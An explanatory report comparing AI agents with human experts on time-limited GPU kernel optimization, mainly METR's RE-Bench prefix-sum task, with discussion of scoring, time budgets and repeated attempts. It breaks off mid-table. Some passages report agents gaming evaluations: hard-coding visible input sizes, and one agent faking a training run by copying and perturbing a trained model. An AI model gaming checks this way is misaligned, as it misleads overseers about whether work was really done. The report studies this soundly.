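# AI agents against human experts on time-limited kernel optimization tasks

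## Kernels, performance engineers and matched time budgets

A kernel is a small program that carries out one computation, such as adding two lists of numbers or multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. Neural networks run as long sequences of kernels, so making one kernel faster saves computing time on every run that uses it. Performance engineers, programmers who make code run faster on given hardware, do this work. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, a 2025 report from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, estimates very roughly that optimized kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. Engineers often earn thousands of dollars per kernel, and METR thought the leading AI laboratories probably spend around five engineer-years making each new model architecture run fast.

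In November 2024, METR published a kernel-writing task that both AI agents and human experts had attempted. Researchers and companies have since run several such comparisons, some with the same time limit for agents and experts. To interpret the results, readers need to know what makes a kernel fast, how testers score it, and what it means to give a person and a machine the same time budget.

### Why memory often sets the pace

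A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Its main memory is large but slow relative to those units, and a much smaller, faster memory is on the chip beside them. A kernel reads its inputs from main memory, computes, and writes its results back. Reading and computing can overlap, so the running time is roughly the longer of the two times, as NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* explains.

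Kernels usually spend longer reading and writing memory than doing arithmetic. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives rounded figures for NVIDIA's B200 chip of about 2,000 trillion operations a second on its matrix units and about 8 trillion bytes a second to and from main memory. That is 250 operations per byte, and a kernel that does fewer leaves the arithmetic units idle while data arrives. Many common kernels do far fewer. NVIDIA gives 0.25 operations per byte for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and under 10 for layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values. Large matrix multiplications are the main exception, but their ratio depends on how many inputs are handled together. One layer in NVIDIA's table does 315 operations per byte with 512 inputs and about 1 with a single input.

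Performance engineers spend much of their time on memory traffic. One standard technique is fusion, which merges a kernel that writes a result to main memory with the next kernel that reads it back, so that the result stays on the chip. Another is tiling, which means loading a small square of a matrix once and using it many times before discarding it. In MLC's simplified example, widening the tile from 16 by 16 to 64 by 64 raises the work done per byte from 8 operations to 32. Engineers also store numbers in fewer bytes, split the job into enough pieces to occupy every part of the chip, and arrange for the next piece to load while the current one computes.

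AMD's *Performance guidelines* describe optimization as a cycle in which engineers time the code, work out whether memory or arithmetic limits its speed, address that limit, and time the code again. The diagnosis matters because reducing arithmetic rarely speeds up a kernel that is waiting on memory.

How much of this an engineer does by hand depends on the language. In CUDA, NVIDIA's own system, programmers traditionally manage individual threads and decide what goes into on-chip memory and when. Triton, which OpenAI released as version 1.0 in 2021, looks like Python and works at a higher level. The programmer describes operations on a whole block of numbers, and the compiler groups the memory reads, manages the on-chip memory and schedules the work inside each of the GPU's processor cores. The programmer still divides the problem among the cores and coordinates them. OpenAI reported that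 about 25 lines of Triton were enough for a matrix multiplication at peak speed. NVIDIA has since introduced its own block-based system, CUDA Tile, and *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*, by NVIDIA engineers, describes a way to run existing Triton code through it.

### A worked example: the prefix sum

A prefix sum, or running total, replaces each number in a list with the sum of everything up to and including it, so 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1, 3, 6, 10. METR's 2024 task used a kernel of this type, which involves most of the difficulties of kernel work.

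The obvious way to compute running totals is a loop that adds each number to a total and records the result. It does about one addition per number, which is as few as possible. But each addition needs the result of the one before, so the loop can't use the thousands of threads a GPU can run in parallel. Harris, Sengupta and Owens describe the usual solution, cutting the list into blocks, in *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA*. The numbers below come from *Deep dive into CUDA Scan Kernels* (2026), a programmer's tutorial.

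| Stage | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 2 3 4 | 5 6 7 8 |
| Running totals inside each block | 1 3 6 10 | 5 11 18 26 |
| Sum of all earlier blocks | 0 | 10 |
| Final result | 1 3 6 10 | 15 21 28 36 |

Both blocks compute their own running totals at the same time. Block 2's totals are then too small by 10, the sum of block 1. A running total over the block sums gives the correction for every block, and a last step adds the corrections in parallel. The running totals inside a block can also be computed in parallel, by doubling the distance between the values added at each step. The first step adds to each number its left neighbor, which turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 1, 3, 5, 7. The second adds the value two places to the left, which gives 1, 3, 6, 10. A block of 1,024 numbers takes ten such steps instead of 1,023 additions in a row.

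With the additions spread out like this, memory traffic becomes the limit. A prefix sum does about one addition for each 4-byte number it reads and each 4-byte number it writes, or an eighth of an operation per byte. That is far below the threshold of 250, which assumes the matrix units, and also far below the threshold for the slower units that an ordinary running total uses. The speed therefore depends mainly on how often the data crosses between main memory and the chip. *Single-pass Parallel Prefix Scan with Decoupled Look-back* (Merrill and Garland, 2016) compares this traffic across methods. For a list of *n* numbers, the three-stage method above moves about 4*n*, because it reads and writes the whole list to make the block totals, then reads and writes it again to add the corrections. A variant whose first pass only sums each block, without writing the running totals, moves about 3*n*.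 The minimum is 2*n*, one read and one write for each number, the same as a plain copy.

If *n* is a billion and each number takes 4 bytes, moving 2*n* numbers means moving 8 billion bytes. A B200 can move 8 trillion bytes a second, so this takes 1 millisecond. The three-stage method needs at least 2 milliseconds, however efficient its arithmetic is.

Reaching 2*n* is harder than it sounds. In the simplest method, each block waits for its left neighbor's finished total before passing along its own, which brings back the serial chain. Merrill and Garland calculated that on an older GPU, with 256 numbers to a block, the delay in passing messages would limit such a kernel to 490 million numbers a second, when the memory could support 18 billion. In their own method, each block publishes its sum at once, and later blocks look back over the published sums, adding them up until they reach a block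 whose full running total is ready. *Deep dive into CUDA Scan Kernels* reports timings for about 4.2 million numbers on an NVIDIA H100. The waiting chain took 0.91 milliseconds, a basic three-stage version took 0.060, and NVIDIA's library routine, which uses the look-back idea, took 0.019. The waiting chain was about 15 times slower than the three-stage version despite moving half as much data, so an engineer who chose between them by memory traffic alone would have picked the slower one and found out only by running it.

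### Agents, scaffolds and scores

An agent is a language model that can write files, run code, read the results and try again. On a kernel task it goes through much the same cycle as an engineer. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a test from the chip maker AMD, gave each agent up to an hour per task and a folder with the code and the commands to compile, check and time it. Speed counted only if the kernel compiled and gave correct answers. The correctness check needs care because, when agents wrote kernels from scratch, many of the results failed on input sizes the agents had not seen. The agents had built the visible sizes into the code.

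The scaffold is the software around the model that provides its tools, keeps its notes and controls when it tries again, and it can change the result considerably. KernelBench, a set of 270 kernel-writing tasks, originally came with very little scaffolding. METR built a scaffold that ran eight attempts at once. Whenever one finished, the scaffold started another from an earlier attempt, chosen partly for its speed, up to 300 attempts per problem for most models. The best results from the same three models averaged a 1.81× speedup on METR's revised set of tasks, against 1.05× from the original runs. METR attributed the improvement mainly to the scaffold and better prompts. The new runs also cost up to $35 each, compared with around $1 for the old ones, so some of the gain may come from the bigger budget.

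Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, so a kernel that goes from 4 milliseconds to 2 has a speedup of 2×. Speedups are hard to compare across tasks because they depend on how slow the starting code was. Younesian and colleagues found average speedups of 3.7× to 6.9× when agents replaced ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard Python library for neural networks, but only 1.6× to 2.1× when they started from existing Triton kernels. The average speedup also depends on the type of average used. On 24 kernels for AMD chips, one agent had an arithmetic mean of 6.69× and a geometric mean, which gives very large values less weight, of 3.31×.

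A normalized score deals with part of this by fixing two points on the scale. The starting code gets 0, and a reference solution, a strong solution written by the task's authors, gets 1:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{start}}{\text{reference} - \text{start}}$$

For running times, it makes sense to use the logarithm of the time in the formula, so that each halving adds the same amount to the score. Suppose the starting code takes 4 milliseconds and the reference takes 1. The base-2 logarithms of 4, 2 and 1 are 2, 1 and 0, so a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds scores (1 − 2) / (0 − 2) = 0.5 after one of the two halvings needed to match the reference. If the formula used milliseconds directly, the same kernel would score 0.67, and the second halving would add only 0.33.

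Scores can exceed 1. A kernel that ran in half a millisecond would score 1.5, though this isn't possible for the billion-number prefix sum on a B200, where the hardware limits the time to at least 1 millisecond. The scale also depends on how good the reference solution is. If the reference had taken 2 milliseconds, the kernel that scored 0.5 would have scored 1.

### Four meanings of an equal budget

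A time budget is the total working time that a person or an agent may spend on one task, in a single attempt or several. Giving both sides eight hours still leaves many conditions of the comparison unspecified, such as how many attempts each side can make.

A matched budget of eight hours can mean eight hours of clock time. An agent writes and tests kernels far faster than a person, so it gets through many more versions in that time. It can also be copied, and eight copies running in parallel do 64 hours of work in one eight-hour day. A limit on clock time alone doesn't prevent this.

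Counting total hours closes that gap, since eight copies may then have only one hour each. But someone still has to choose how to divide the hours. An agent that gets stuck early does better with many short attempts, of which the tester keeps the best (best-of-*k*, for *k* attempts), while one that keeps improving does better with a single long run. Engineers don't have this choice, because they still remember the first attempt when they start over. People also plan differently for a day than for a week, as METR (2026) points out in a survey of ways to measure agents' ability, so an engineer's result two hours into an eight-hour session may differ from what the same engineer would achieve if told to finish in two. METR recommends telling both sides the budget and the scoring rule beforehand.

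Matching budgets by money gives a different comparison from matching them by time. At $150 an hour, the rate METR has used for skilled optimization work, eight hours of an engineer's time costs $1,200. That would pay for about 34 agent runs at $35 each, the upper figure from METR's 2025 kernel work. The same money can also buy very different numbers of attempts from different models. In that work, OpenAI's o1 cost eight times as much as the other models, and METR gave it 40 attempts per problem and the others 300.

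The last option is to match computing resources, above all the number of GPUs available for testing. This can limit an agent more than a person. Timing a kernel properly requires an otherwise idle GPU, so eight copies of an agent sharing one GPU have to queue, while an engineer leaves the GPU idle when thinking. How much the cost of testing matters depends on the problem. Running the candidate kernels made up 27% of the cost of one of METR's 2025 agents and 2.5% of another's. On a different problem, speeding up the training of a small language model, METR (2026) gave agents constant access to four multi-GPU machines, and experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR argues that a budget should include such costs along with wages and model fees.

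The winner can depend on which of these definitions is used, because agents and people gain from extra budget at different rates. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents solve many problems cheaply and then stop making much progress, so returns on spending fall off faster for them than for people. The agent then leads at small budgets and the person at large ones, with a crossover point where their scores are equal. Switching from clock time to total hours, or from hours to dollars, changes how much work the agent may do for the same eight hours of human effort, which can change who leads. A result at one budget is therefore a poor guide to the result at the next larger one unless scores have stopped rising, and the scores of METR's 2025 kernel agents were still rising at 200 to 300 attempts. Plotting score against budget for both sides avoids the problem but takes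 many more measurements. METR has also proposed stating the crossover in dollars. Where an agent leads at every budget, there is no crossover, and METR suggests comparing what each side has to spend to reach the same score.

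## November 2024: METR's Triton kernel task and its result

In November 2024, METR released the Research Engineering Bench, or RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that it had given to both AI agents and human experts. One of them, "Optimize a Kernel", was to make a GPU compute a prefix sum as fast as possible. An agent running OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts.

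METR's interest in the comparison went beyond kernels. If AI systems could do the research that improves AI systems, METR argued, AI development might outpace society's ability to adapt. RE-Bench measures how well agents can do a single day of machine learning engineering. Neev Parikh, a member of METR's technical staff, explained the design in December 2024 in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*

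### The seven tasks

METR looked for problems on which a solver could make some progress quickly but would still have room to improve after eight hours. Each problem starts from an existing implementation, and the solver tries to improve a single score. METR avoided problems whose solutions were widely available online, because a model might reproduce them from memory. The hardware also had to be affordable, and none of the seven tasks requires more than six GPUs.

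METR scored the kernel task and "Optimize LLM Foundry" on running time. Three other tasks concern loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors, and the last two concern how often a model's answers succeed. Apart from the kernel, the tasks were:

| Task | What the solver had to do |
|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does |
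| Scaling law experiment | Predict the best settings for a training run, and the resulting loss, from runs at most a fifth as large |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations |
| Fix embedding | Repair a language model after METR had scrambled the layer that turns words into numbers |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Train a small, old model to answer questions well enough that a larger model prefers its answers to a baseline's |
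| Rust code contests | Write a scaffold that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming contest problems in the language Rust |

Some of these tasks are contrived, as Parikh acknowledged. One, for example, calls for a language model that avoids division, which nobody needs. METR included the restriction because the standard techniques don't work under it, so a solver has to come up with something new.

### The experts

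According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), the human results in RE-Bench come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people with professional machine learning experience. The attempts total 568 hours and average about ten per task. METR found these experts through its staff's professional networks, among applicants who had passed earlier rounds of hiring for its own research and engineering jobs, and by contacting graduate students. Many had no PhD, and Parikh described some of those as world-leading engineers.

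METR gave experts tasks that suited their experience, and most did only one. They usually worked for eight hours straight, though some spread the time out. They connected remotely to a machine nearly identical to the one the agents used, and they could browse the web and use language models such as ChatGPT. It's unclear how much the experts used these models, because METR didn't record their sessions. It kept full transcripts of the agents' work, but only a log of the experts' scores and some notes on their ideas.

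METR asked the experts to reach a good score within two hours and the best score they could within eight. These goals can conflict because an engineer who spends the first two hours reading about GPU memory has little to show by then, but one who rushes to get a quick improvement may have to abandon that design later. METR acknowledges that having both goals may have lowered the experts' scores at two and eight hours.

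### The agents

METR tested agents based on o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and on two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used two scaffolds, Modular and AIDE. Modular, which METR wrote, is a simple loop in which the model runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. AIDE, which is open source, has the model edit a single Python file and searches a tree of solutions. Parikh said that o1-preview did much better with AIDE, while the newer Claude did somewhat better with Modular. One possible reason is that o1-preview tended to answer questions instead of taking actions, and AIDE requires less independent action, but Parikh did not put much weight on this explanation.

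On average, an eight-hour agent run took in 29 million tokens (word fragments), produced half a million and cost $123 in model fees. METR had put fairly little effort into adapting the agents to the tasks and strongly expected better scaffolds and prompts to raise their scores. Parikh mentioned that the agents often left their GPUs idle and that a tool for managing GPU jobs might help.

METR compared agents and human experts by working time, counting an agent's hours across all its attempts. Sixteen half-hour attempts therefore used up an eight-hour limit. Parikh said that METR chose time over money because it was simpler. With a dollar budget, METR would have wanted to vary spending on computing and labor separately, which is hard when each human attempt takes a full working day.

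### What the kernel task required

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a kernel task built on the prefix sum. The solver writes a Python function that takes the numbers and returns their running totals, using a fast Triton kernel. The scoring program compares the result with a known correct answer and measures how long the kernel took. Because a GPU can keep working after the Python program has moved on, the scoring program has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the timer.

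In RE-Bench, METR supplied a simple, slow version of the function and tests of whether a new kernel computed the same thing. The kernels ran on NVIDIA's H100. Parikh said that the best possible kernel probably depends on the generation of GPU, but that none of the solutions, as far as Parikh knew, made serious use of features specific to the H100. Parikh suspected that some of the information needed to use them wasn't public.

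Solvers could use any language, including CUDA and Triton, but METR expected the best solution to be in Triton. Its reference solution and the best kernels from the experts and the agents all used Triton. Since Triton's compiler handles much of the detail, the gap between two Triton kernels probably comes mostly from larger decisions, such as how to divide the list and how many times to read it.

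Both agents and people could check their score at any time. The agents had one command that scored their current code and another that listed their earlier scores. METR noted that on RE-Bench tasks they could also read the entire scoring function. A solver who had written ten versions of a kernel could score each one and build on the fastest. This matters more for kernels than for many other kinds of programming because the fastest design is hard to predict, as the slowness of the waiting-chain method for prefix sums shows.

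The experts could look up the several published methods for prefix sums. Parikh believed the agents had web access too, but METR didn't see them use it to find documentation. Parikh also recalled that giving the agents relevant papers hadn't helped much. Experts typically spent their first hour or two on research, while the agents wrote some code within minutes and ran it to see what happened.

### How running time became a score

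RE-Bench normalizes scores so that the starting code gets 0 and the reference solution gets 1. Each task's designer wrote its reference solution, usually over several days and sometimes about a week, after reading up on the best techniques. These solutions were hard to match in a day. METR reports that experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours across all RE-Bench tasks.

METR meant the first improvements to be easy so that even weak solvers would score above zero. A rise from 0 to 0.2 is therefore much less impressive than a rise from 0.8 to 1. Parikh and the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, agreed that doubling a score takes more than double the skill or effort.

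Labenz also suggested that scores are linear in running time, and Parikh roughly agreed. A logarithmic scale would change the gaps between scores and could change an average over many attempts. But a faster kernel scores higher on either scale, so the choice of scale doesn't affect whether an agent or a person wrote the fastest one.

### The fastest kernel

On the kernel task, o1-preview scored higher than every other agent and every person. Overall, the agents were much weaker than this result suggests, ranking between about the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts at eight hours across the seven tasks. The kernel task's author wrote comments explaining how the winning kernel worked. Parikh called it a very good solution.

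But Parikh also said that the winning agent's kernel was not close to the theoretical best. A METR employee later produced a faster one by combining several ideas from the experts' and o1-preview's solutions. Being able to read all those solutions first gave the employee a large advantage over the earlier solvers.

Parikh also remarked that people struggled with this task, which makes the agent's win less surprising and raises the question of how good the experts were at writing kernels. Many people who train neural networks never write one, because libraries such as PyTorch already contain the kernels they need. METR tried to match experts to tasks, but it could choose only from the people available.

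Parikh acknowledged that, although METR had come as close to expert performance as it could with that pool, it had little access to the most skilled people, some of whom work at the leading AI laboratories. Parikh's example was a very talented GPU engineer at NVIDIA, whom METR would have had no way to recruit. Parikh expected that the agents' overall ranking would have dropped if such people had taken part. A performance engineer who writes kernels every day might well have beaten o1-preview's kernel in eight hours. METR's result doesn't settle this, but the improved kernel that its employee wrote afterwards shows that further improvement was possible.

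### The best attempt and the typical attempt

METR compared the best of many agent attempts with the best of a few human ones. This favors the side with more attempts, even if its attempts are no better on average. If 40 agent attempts and 10 expert attempts were all equally likely to produce the fastest kernel, an agent would come first 80% of the time.

Agents could come first even if most of their attempts were worse. Suppose that only one agent attempt in 20 beats the best expert. A typical attempt would lose, but the chance that at least one of 40 independent attempts wins would be

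$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a record can't be used to estimate how an ordinary run will go. A company that ran o1-preview once on the same task, for half an hour or eight hours, should not have expected to get the winning kernel.

For kernels, however, the best attempt has practical value. A company that wants a fast kernel can run 40 attempts, test them all and keep the fastest one that gives correct answers. As Parikh pointed out, it still has to pay for the other 39, since nobody knows in advance which attempt will be the good one. The approach also requires a score that the solver can trust and a problem that can start afresh each time. The kernel task meets both requirements, but plenty of other work meets neither, such as a job in which a mistake is hard to undo.

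METR dropped RE-Bench's scaling law experiment from its later tests because agents often did well by guessing good numbers, and taking the best of many attempts unfairly rewarded lucky guesses. An agent that guesses the right settings for one training run hasn't learned how to predict the settings for the next. A kernel, however, is itself the product the user wants, and a fast one found partly by luck will still be fast the next time it runs.

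### One kernel out of many

The result also covers only one function, a prefix sum, which is short and self-contained and has answers that are easy to check. An agent that does well on it might do badly on matrix multiplication, where keeping the arithmetic units busy is a bigger part of the problem, or on a kernel that fuses several steps of a neural network.

METR's work on KernelBench in early 2025 covered more than 200 problems, which gives a much broader picture of what agents can do. But no human experts attempted those problems under the same conditions, and METR listed this as a limitation because it makes the agents' scores hard to interpret. Without that comparison, a kernel that runs twice as fast as the starting code could be excellent work or something a competent engineer would write in an hour. RE-Bench's human expert results make it possible to tell which, but only for one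 kernel.

METR informally compared the KernelBench agents' code with the best code experts had published. It found that none of the agents' kernels was as novel or sophisticated as FlashAttention 2, an open-source kernel for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. The agents also failed when METR prompted them to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. METR attributed this partly to its own scaffold and to limits on how much the models could write at once. One of the agents used the full version of o1, the successor to the model that had beaten every expert on the prefix sum.

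## How the length and division of the budget changed the 2024 result

Across all of RE-Bench, the winner depended on the time budget. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At 8 hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. *Technical Performance*, Stanford HAI's review of AI progress, gives the two-hour and 32-hour ratios.

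These are averages over seven tasks, and the ratios can be misleading. Scores start at 0, so the agents' fourfold lead at two hours partly reflects how little the experts had achieved by then. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 would be enough to produce it. The experts' twofold lead at 32 hours is a large absolute gap, because they already averaged 0.64 at 8 hours. The experts' lead at 8 hours was narrow, but the agents took a long time to close it. Labenz, the interviewer from The Cognitive Revolution, read METR's graph as showing that agents with 64 hours came close to what experts reached in 8.

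Little can be learned about the kernel task from averages across all seven tasks. On the kernel task, o1-preview wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts, who had eight hours each. Stanford HAI also lists Triton kernels among the tasks on which agents match experts and finish sooner. But neither fact shows how agents and experts scored at each budget. If agents won the kernel task at every budget but lost the other six at long budgets, the average could still show the experts overtaking them. So the experts may have needed more than eight hours to overtake the agents on the kernel task, or may never have overtaken them.

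### Sixteen short runs or one long one

An agent's eight hours could be used for one long run, four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs. Under best-of-*k*, the agent's result is its highest score across these runs. The tester records the score at the end of each run, deletes the agent's work and restarts the agent on a fresh copy of the task.

Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that all the models METR tested did much better with sixteen fresh starts than with one eight-hour run. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with half-hour runs and o1-preview with two-hour runs, so a two-hour budget allowed Claude four attempts and o1-preview only one.

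Short runs helped because the agents often made some progress within 15 minutes and then got stuck. They kept returning to their first approach after it had stopped working. Some repeatedly ran out of GPU memory, and others built on an unfounded assumption and never checked it. The agents' own limited memory was probably not the main cause. METR's scaffold cut long messages short and saved the full text in files, which the agents rarely opened. Parikh thought the bigger problem was that the agents couldn't plan and carry out a coherent series of steps for long enough.

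Restarting discards a bad assumption, but also anything useful the agent has learned. Parikh called this inefficient and suggested passing information from one run to the next. The 2024 scores may therefore understate what the same models could have done with eight hours.

Extra runs can make up for a weaker model, but they add to the total time used. When METR tested DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, on six of the RE-Bench tasks in early 2025, it split each time budget into half-hour runs. With 16 hours, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as o1 with one hour.

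### How METR assembled the 32-hour human score

No expert worked on a task for 32 hours, so METR estimated a 32-hour score by taking eight-hour attempts by four different experts and keeping the best result. For the 16-hour score, it used attempts by two experts. It drew many such groups at random and averaged their best scores, and it did the same with the agents' runs.

Suppose four experts score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on a task. Their average, 0.6, is the 8-hour score. The better scores in the six possible pairs of experts are 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and their average, 0.77, is the 16-hour score. The 32-hour score is 0.9, the best of all four. The estimate rises by half between 8 and 32 hours, although no expert worked for more than 8 hours.

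The 32-hour figure is thus what a company could expect if it hired four experts for a day each, had them work separately and used the best of their solutions. One engineer with four days might do better, since each day's work would build on the last. But picking the best of four people also selects for skill, which repeated runs of a single model can't do. An average engineer might not reach the 32-hour score even in two weeks. METR cautions that the method might not accurately represent how well people would do with more time.

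The method also limits the human scores, because METR had about ten expert attempts per task and no group drawn from those ten can score higher than the best of them. Labenz noticed that the human curve seemed to bend downward at the longest budgets and guessed that people were nearing the limit of what the tasks allowed. The small number of attempts could produce the same bend even if people would have kept improving.

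### The chance of at least one excellent kernel

If each run has a chance *p* of producing an excellent kernel, the chance that at least one of *k* independent runs does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each half-hour run has a 10% chance of producing an excellent kernel, four runs have a 34% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The third column of the table shows the figures for longer budgets. The fourth column shows the figures if each run has a 20% chance on half of all problems and no chance on the other half, so that a single run still succeeds 10% of the time on average.

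| Total time | Half-hour runs | 10% chance on every problem | 20% on half the problems, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 34% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 16 | 81% | 49% |
| 32 hours | 64 | over 99% | 50% |

At two hours the two cases look almost the same. By 32 hours, the agent in the third column almost always succeeds, while the one in the fourth has stopped improving at 50%. Separate runs still use the same model, so if that model can't find the idea a problem needs, every run will fail. A tester who knows only the average success rate of single runs can't tell which case applies.

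Real problems probably lie between these extremes, with some very hard for the agent and few strictly impossible. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a theoretical paper on how to use computing power for repeated attempts, derives the failure rate for such cases. If *p* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, doubling the number of runs roughly halves the failures, so going from 32 runs to 64 cuts them from 3% to 1.5%. If *p* is 10% for every problem, the same doubling cuts them from 3.4% to 0.1%. Failures fall more slowly when *p* varies because the problems still unsolved after many runs are mostly those that another run is unlikely to solve.

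By the same formula, two-hour runs in the third column are worthwhile only if each has more than a 34% chance of success, and a single eight-hour run only if its chance is above 81%. An agent that spends most of the day repeating its first idea is unlikely to reach 81%, but an engineer who spends the morning reading and the afternoon writing a good kernel might.

### Picking the winner

Repeated runs help only if someone can tell which result is good. RE-Bench's scoring command makes this easy, but it can be the main difficulty on other problems. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, the share of problems with at least one correct answer eventually passed 95%. But when the researchers chose answers by majority vote or another model's ratings instead of a perfect checker, the results leveled off before 100 attempts.

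Kernel tests are much better than a majority vote, but they can still pass a wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* finds that an imperfect checker does nearly as well as a perfect one when there are few runs, but that with many runs its success rate levels off. Suppose 10% of runs give an excellent kernel, and the tests pass all of these plus 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 kernels, 100 excellent ones and 45 others pass. Picking at random from these 145 gives an excellent kernel 69% of the time, and more runs won't raise that figure.

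Picking the fastest kernel can be riskier than picking one at random. A kernel that skips part of the computation may well run faster than a complete one, and it would then be picked if the tests missed the error. If each run has a 1% chance of producing such a kernel, the chance of getting at least one is 15% in 16 runs and 47% in 64.

On Optimize LLM Foundry, RE-Bench's other running-time task, one agent shortened the script's running time by skipping the training. It copied an already trained model and made small random changes to some of its weights, which made it look as if training had taken place. Parikh called this cheating. The more runs a tester does, the more important it is to read the winning code as well as its score.

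### The plateau and the crossover point

Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) why an agent can lead early and lose later. They compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree, and the human expert to a person who picks more slowly but can reach every apple. Every hour, each picks a fixed proportion of the remaining apples within reach, so progress slows as the tree empties.

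Let *λ* be the share of apples within the agent's reach, and let *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>H</sub> be the rates at which the agent and the person find them. After *x* hours of working alone, each has picked

$$\text{agent: } \lambda\,(1 - e^{-r_A x}) \qquad \text{person: } 1 - e^{-r_H x}$$

The agent can't pick more than a share *λ* of the apples, however long it works. The table uses made-up values that roughly reproduce the RE-Bench pattern. The agent can reach half the apples (*λ* = 0.5), and its picking rate is 0.8 an hour, compared with 0.11 for the person. In the third column, the person also spends the first hour reading, which isn't part of Cunningham and Shetty's model.

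| Total time | Agent | Person, after an hour of reading | Person, with no reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 54% | 59% |
| 32 hours | 50% | 97% | 97% |

In this example, the two have picked equal amounts after about 7.3 hours. In RE-Bench, the agents' and experts' scores were equal at some point between 2 and 8 hours, probably nearer 8, because the experts led only narrowly at 8 hours.

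Running the agent again for another eight hours adds almost nothing in this model, because it can reach only apples it has already picked. Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one person without two agents being as good as two people. Their model also suggests dividing a budget between the agent and the person. In the example, the agent should work alone for about 2.3 hours, until another hour of its time would yield no more than another hour of the person's. If the person then takes over for the rest of an eight-hour budget, including the hour of reading, they pick 65% of the apples between them, while neither would get past 54% alone. RE-Bench didn't test this division, although its experts could use language models as they worked.

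*PaperBench* (2025) found a similar pattern when the task was replicating machine learning papers from scratch. It compared three human attempts at each of four papers with an agent based on o1 that worked for 36 hours. The agent led at first, but its scores mostly leveled off after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. The crossover came much later than in RE-Bench, so the crossover time on one kind of task does not reliably predict the time on another.

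The o1 agent plateaued within a single long run. RE-Bench agents improved more steadily with repeated runs. Their average scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled and were still rising at 64 hours. This steady rise doesn't fit a strict ceiling on what agents can do, but an average over several tasks can keep rising after scores on some of them have stopped improving. The rise would also be expected if many problems were very hard for the agents but not impossible.

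Agents now plateau at larger budgets than they did in 2024. In a 2025 forum discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR employee said that on another set of tasks, agents seemed to stop improving quite early, but that this might be out of date. When METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model in 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stalled early, while newer models kept improving as spending reached thousands of dollars.

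Agents have become much better at RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page compiled from METR's records of its runs, gives a pass rate of about 1% for o1-preview and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. But pass rates don't show how scores rise with more time, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, found no later results comparing short and long budgets. The crossover between 2 and 8 hours therefore describes the agents of 2024, and current agents may well stay ahead for longer.

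### Does a two-hour limit measure reading speed?

On one RE-Bench task, experts' scores barely rose during the first hours, while they were reading, then climbed steeply. *PaperBench* also found that human scores rose slowly at first, and suggested that people might have been digesting the paper. One could object that a two-hour limit mostly measures reading speed. An engineer who already knew the code would start further ahead, and performance engineers often work on code they know. The same objection applies to Anthropic's timed hiring test for performance engineers.

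Reading time probably explains a good part of the agents' early lead, and METR's request for good scores at both two and eight hours may have added to it. In the apple-picking example, removing the hour of reading doubles the person's score at two hours, so the agent's score falls from four times the person's to twice. The numbers are made up, but they show that a slow start can account for much of a large ratio even when the agent does work faster. A direct test would give experts time to study the code before the clock starts, which RE-Bench didn't do.

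The number of attempts on each side and the experts' difficulty with the task explain the kernel result better than reading speed does. The experts had eight hours, so even those who spent two of them reading had six left to write and test kernels, and o1-preview still produced the fastest one.

Reading time is also worth counting because a company that needs a faster kernel by the afternoon has to pay for the hours an engineer spends learning the code. An agent that starts work in minutes saves most of that cost. Running many attempts in parallel saves more time, but as Labenz and Parikh discussed, this advantage shrinks when each attempt uses a scarce resource, such as time on expensive GPUs.

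A fast start matters more on shorter jobs. Two hours of reading would use up all of a two-hour job, a quarter of an eight-hour day and a twentieth of a 40-hour week. For an engineer who maintains the same kernels for a year, that reading takes up little of the total time, but a contractor who sees new code every day has to repeat it for each job. The agents' lead at two hours therefore matters most for small jobs on unfamiliar code, and it is weak evidence about who would write the better kernel in a week.

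## 2025: Why agents did better on the kernel task than on other research tasks

The kernel task was the only one of RE-Bench's seven tasks on which o1-preview beat every expert. If it won because kernels are quick to test, agents should also do well on other work that is quick to test. If it won because few of the experts wrote kernels for a living, its win is weak evidence about how agents compare with specialists. These and three other explanations lead to different predictions:

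| Possible reason for the agents' success on kernels | What should then happen elsewhere |
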